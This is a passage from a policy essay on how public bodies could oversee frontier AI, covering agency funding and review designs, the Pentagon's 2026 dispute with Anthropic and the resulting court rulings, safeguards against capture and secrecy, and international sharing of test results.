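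Regulators are usually funded by annual grants from Congress or by fees from the companies they regulate, and each creates a dependence. Grants let politicians punish a regulator for an unwelcome finding, while fees can make its staff feel that they work for the companies. Rasser prefers grants. Rosenbacke and colleagues would fund their proposed body through a pooled levy on developers and investors, with no contributor paying more than 20%. That cap requires at least five contributors, so the body could not start with four developers alone. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a good compromise. Its licensees pay fees that cover nearly all its budget, but Congress sets the size of that budget, so a power plant's owner can't cut an inspector's pay in retaliation for a finding.

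The agency would also need classified computers and staff with clearances. AEI's *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* calls for connecting CAISI directly to the national security agencies. Borrowing NSA specialists for a year or two would help, provided the civilian agency writes the findings. If the agency depends on the NSA for all its classified information, it may sign conclusions it cannot check.

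### What the main designs would do

Rasser's agency would review each frontier model for 30 days before release, have outsiders validate the work, and put its findings in writing. A credible, urgent threat would start a separate 72-hour review. The agency could then issue a temporary order, but would owe a full written determination within 30 days. If it missed a deadline, the order would lapse. The remedy would depend on what it found:

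- For a narrow way round the safeguards, the company would fix it and monitor use.
- For a moderate increase in what criminals could do, it would limit access and keep better logs.
- For a high-risk ability behind weak safeguards, it would face temporary restrictions until it repaired them.
- For an acute threat to national security, it would receive an emergency order, and officials would begin a classified review.

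In June, Anthropic would have argued for the first of these descriptions, because it thought Amazon's technique was narrow. David Sacks would have argued for one of the last two. Under Rasser's scale, an official would have had to say which description fitted and show the evidence, though this would not have settled the disagreement.

Developers test their own models for months, so 72 hours sounds far too short. Rasser replies that the agency would be checking one specific claim against results it already had from the earlier review. That is a good answer for a model the agency knows well, but a weaker one for a foreign model or one the company has changed since the review.

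OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes making CAISI permanent, with a director who reports to a Cabinet-level official. Once CAISI had built up its staff and classified computing, the most capable models would need a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response, but would still decide whether to release the model. Certified outsiders would also periodically examine the developer's security, its internal use of its models, and its progress towards AI that improves itself.

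The duty to publish a response is a useful addition to the present voluntary reviews. But a developer could release its model without penalty if CAISI ran out of time, even for lack of staff. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity. Developers would gain from keeping the agency small, so Congress should not make the evaluation compulsory until it has protected the agency's budget. OpenAI also wants the federal law to override state laws on the same risks. If that happened before CAISI was ready, California's reporting office could lose its role with nothing to replace it.

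*Who Can Say No?*, by Rosenbacke and colleagues, proposes that a company write a record before it acts on an important decision. The record would show who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and how, who made it, whether anyone could still stop or undo it, and what happened afterwards. An independent supervisor would read the full record. The public would get a summary that names the person who decided but not the critics, so that a junior employee can object safely. Each AI agent would also have a named owner, a stated purpose and an expiry date.

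Such a record would have answered several questions that METR's findings left open about the Hugging Face break-in, including who decided that the agents were isolated well enough. Under the proposal, each developer would also publish how long it took to build a model and how long outsiders took to check it. If the next model starts training before anyone has dealt with the problems in the last one, the company has built up what the proposal calls "review debt".

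The proposed independent body would have five to seven members, who would judge whether companies' answers about control include a named person, a date, a number and a stopping mechanism that someone has used or tested. It would not test models or regulate anyone. Three of the proposal's authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they may overrate its value. Still, records are easy to keep and don't depend on a new body. A law could require them now and give the body access when it opens.

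### The Pentagon against Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the clearest warning so far that a public body can also abuse its power. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic had passed an 18-month security vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, gave it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

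That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in mass surveillance. The limits were only contractual, because Anthropic could not see how the military used the model or switch it off.

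The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what happened next. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he threatened to name it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, because one treats the company as a danger and the other treats it as essential.

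Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even if unrelated to defence. The formal designation came on 3 March, based on a four-page memo that Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote one business day after Hegseth's announcement. Michael had been negotiating the contract with Amodei, and on 4 March he emailed Amodei that "we are very close here".

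Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because the Pentagon had used two statutes (Anthropic (2026)). The cases have gone in opposite directions:

| Date in 2026 | California federal court | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Judge Rita Lin suspends the measures before it | |
| 8 April | | Three judges refuse to suspend the other designation but speed up the case |
| 27 August | Lin rules for Anthropic on most claims | |
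| 25 September | | The judges uphold the designation by two votes to one |
| 13 October | | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond first. The Pentagon had warned that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during an operation, but dropped that argument once the evidence showed that the company lacked the access to do so. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. The Pentagon was free to buy its AI from another company, but Lin held that Hegseth had no power to order contractors to boycott Anthropic.

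The Washington court considered a different law, a 2018 act on the security of government purchasing. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing Claude in its systems as a national security risk. Judge Neomi Rao agreed and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the court had also been reluctant in April to manage military purchasing during a war.

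By mid-November, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Washington ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its supply chain, while Lin's ruling rejects the wider ban and the boycott.

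The Pentagon has a serious argument that voters elect a president, not Amodei, to run the military. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty commanders face when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses. During the May hearing, Katsas and Rao also stressed how unpredictable AI models are (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). These are good reasons to choose another supplier, but poor reasons to forbid a contractor from using Claude in work unrelated to the military.

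The government's overlapping roles matter more to the design of an oversight body than who wins the court case. In April, while the Pentagon was defending its designation in court, White House officials were discussing with Amodei how they might work together on Mythos, and the NSA was reportedly starting to use it. In June the government put the NSA in charge of deciding which models are covered, then ordered Anthropic's newest models taken offline for foreigners. A presidential memo that month also called for closer partnerships with AI companies and told agencies to protect their models from foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta (2026), *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*).

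Within a few months, the government was Anthropic's customer, regulator, protector and opponent. Even if every official acted honestly, the company could not tell whether a question about safety was really about the contract. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic warned the ruling exposes other companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon.

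An oversight law should therefore keep anyone who buys AI for the government from ruling on its safety. It should also say that refusing a government contract is never a ground for action against a model. The law needs someone to enforce these rules, as the Pentagon's case shows. The statute in Lin's case already required a written finding that nothing less drastic would work, along with notice to congressional committees. Hegseth signed the finding and wrote to the committees, but neither the finding nor the letters described any milder measure he had considered.

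### Who oversees the overseer

Secrecy makes every other failure harder to notice. Leicht's *Locked Down* describes control of AI policy passing from technology entrepreneurs to the intelligence agencies. The administration has also kept its August framework from the public. Some secrets are necessary, but Rosenbacke and colleagues sensibly propose that officials be allowed to classify what a record contains but never the fact that it exists. An agency could then publish how many models it reviewed, how long each review took and how many releases changed as a result, without helping an attacker.

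An inspector general, an internal watchdog who reports to both Congress and the agency's head, could check the classified part. This works only while the inspector general is safe from dismissal. In January 2025 Trump removed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A judge later found the removals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, is harder for a president to interfere with. Rasser proposes that it review the agency regularly, and that the agency expire unless Congress renews it.

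In Congress, members of the intelligence committees can't publicly discuss the NSA findings they see, and members of the commerce committees, who can talk freely, may never see them. A small joint committee with cleared technical staff would help. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) argues that Congress is unprepared and proposes a bipartisan commission on what government's role should be, citing the commission on the 11 September attacks as a precedent. Such a commission could build support for an agency, but it would be a poor substitute for one because it would disband after reporting.

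Fixed, staggered terms help protect an oversight body from political pressure because a new president cannot replace everyone at once, but given the Supreme Court's rulings, an American agency can't rely on them. Written findings protect it better. A president can dismiss a director who found a model dangerous, but the finding stays in the file, and the successor has to explain why it no longer holds. Courts can then compare the finding with the explanation, much as Lin compared the Pentagon's changing explanations.

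Courts are much less useful when an agency does nothing. Since 1985, the Supreme Court has generally barred judges from reviewing an agency's decision not to enforce a law. If officials ignore a warning about a politically favoured company, people at risk may have no one to sue. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that the supervisor record its decisions not to act and let others review them. A statute could require the same of the agency and set a deadline for it to answer formal warnings from its own staff.

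An agency that meets the same few companies every week will tend to adopt their view of what is practical, a problem known as industry capture. Rasser admits the danger but thinks the present system is worse, because June's shutdown began when one chief executive telephoned a Cabinet secretary. That is fair, but an agency can improve on the present system and still be captured. It should disclose its meetings with companies, use several competing evaluators, and assign those evaluators itself. RAND found that both industry groups and federal agencies had set security rules in the nuclear, chemical and health care industries. The inspection body that American nuclear operators founded after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident is effective, but the NRC backs it with the power to shut a plant, and AI developers face no equivalent regulator.

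An oversight body's staff may leave for the developers they oversee, and an official who hopes to join a developer has a reason not to upset it. Dean Ball's move from White House AI policy to OpenAI was legal and not unusual. Federal law limits former officials' lobbying of their old agency, but it generally doesn't stop a tester from taking a technical job at a company they tested. A one-year cooling-off period would help, but the government should pay people for any part of it in which they can't find comparable work. Otherwise the rule would keep away the people the agency needs. OpenAI's plan for experts to serve temporary "tours of duty" at CAISI would bring in expertise quickly, but anyone who plans to return to a developer should not judge that developer or its close rivals.

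### Governments that depend on foreign models

Most governments can't use any of these powers on the companies that matter most to them. Even Britain's institute depends on the consent of American developers. Germany is planning its own institute. LawAI says the German institute will begin as a virtual body that draws on the country's cybersecurity and network agencies, and will stay separate from the authorities that enforce the AI Act. This separation should encourage companies to share information, but it also leaves the institute without a way to act on what it learns.

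The easiest improvement is for governments to share test results. If British testers find a reliable way around a model's safeguards, German testers shouldn't have to spend weeks looking for it again. *Radical Optionality*, a set of policy recommendations, calls for secure channels between governments for information about capabilities and risks. Any sharing agreement would have to specify who may pass a result on, because an agency will not share a dangerous technique if it might reach a third country's intelligence service.

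Under mutual recognition, one government would accept another's review, so a company wouldn't have to repeat the same tests in every country. Rasser proposes starting with security evaluations among the ten governments in an existing network of testing bodies, then agreeing on common standards, and leaving export controls until much later. India, Israel, the Netherlands and Taiwan could join. He argues that a predictable American process would also win back allies who see US export controls as a weapon.

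American and European drug regulators accept many of each other's factory inspections but decide separately which medicines to approve. The Boeing 737 MAX shows why regulators should keep making their own decisions. Foreign regulators had largely relied on American approval of the plane. After its second crash, in March 2019, China and the European Union grounded it before the United States did, and European regulators later made their own checks before letting it fly again. An ally that accepts an American AI review should receive the full findings and keep the right to refuse the model.

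On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, lists the compact's subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

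The G20 is a promising place to seek agreement, because both the United States and China belong to it. But it decides by consensus, so any member can weaken the text, and its declarations are not legally binding. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law. That order is risky for Britain. If the talks take years, its institute will still have no right to demand a model, and ministers will be asking other countries to accept independent checks that British law does not require.

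The compact would be more useful with a few specific duties. A government could promise to tell the others within a day when an incident crosses borders, and to warn them before it orders the shutdown of a model their hospitals use. Neither promise would require a country to reveal how its intelligence agencies work.

### The five tests, applied to a public body

A company officer mostly fails on independence and standing, while public bodies have different weaknesses. In the table, four public bodies are judged by their current powers, and Rasser's agency by what he proposes.

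| Body | Authority to stop | Knowledge of the facts | Independence from pressure | Real consequences for failure | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | No | Partial; access is voluntary | Weak; the director has no protection | None set in advance | Americans only |
| NSA, under the order | No | Strong on threats; access to models is voluntary | Weak; it wants to use the models | Mostly in secret, before committees | Americans only |
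| UK institute | No | Partial; access is voluntary | Partial; it needs the companies' consent | Ministers answer to Parliament | British people only |
| EU AI Office, acting for the Commission | Yes, within the EU | Strong in law; limited on military secrets | Partial; exposed to pressure over trade | Courts can overturn its decisions | EU residents, indirectly |
| Rasser's agency | Yes, temporarily | Strong, if Congress grants access | Partial; a president could probably still dismiss its leaders | Courts, outside audits and an expiry date | Americans only |

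The European office rates best among the existing bodies, but mostly for its formal powers. It is not known to have withdrawn a frontier model, so by Rosenbacke and colleagues' standard, its power to stop one remains unproven.

Real consequences are the weakest point for all of them. Overturning a bad order helps the company that received it, but does nothing about an official who missed a danger. A president could dismiss the director after a failure, but could use the same power after an honest finding. American aviation has a better answer in the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes and can publicly criticise the aviation regulator because the two have been separate since the 1970s. An AI law could give a similar board the right to investigate any serious incident, including what the oversight agency knew and when. The board would publish who made each decision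 and whether they followed the required steps, and any official who ignored a warning would face discipline under rules set beforehand.

A public body's legitimacy with its own citizens depends on whether they can find out what it decided. American voters can't punish their government for an NSA finding that is kept secret from them. A Brazilian hospital has no vote in American elections, so its best hope is that Brazil's government has a right to see the same test results as the US government and has a regulator able to act on them.
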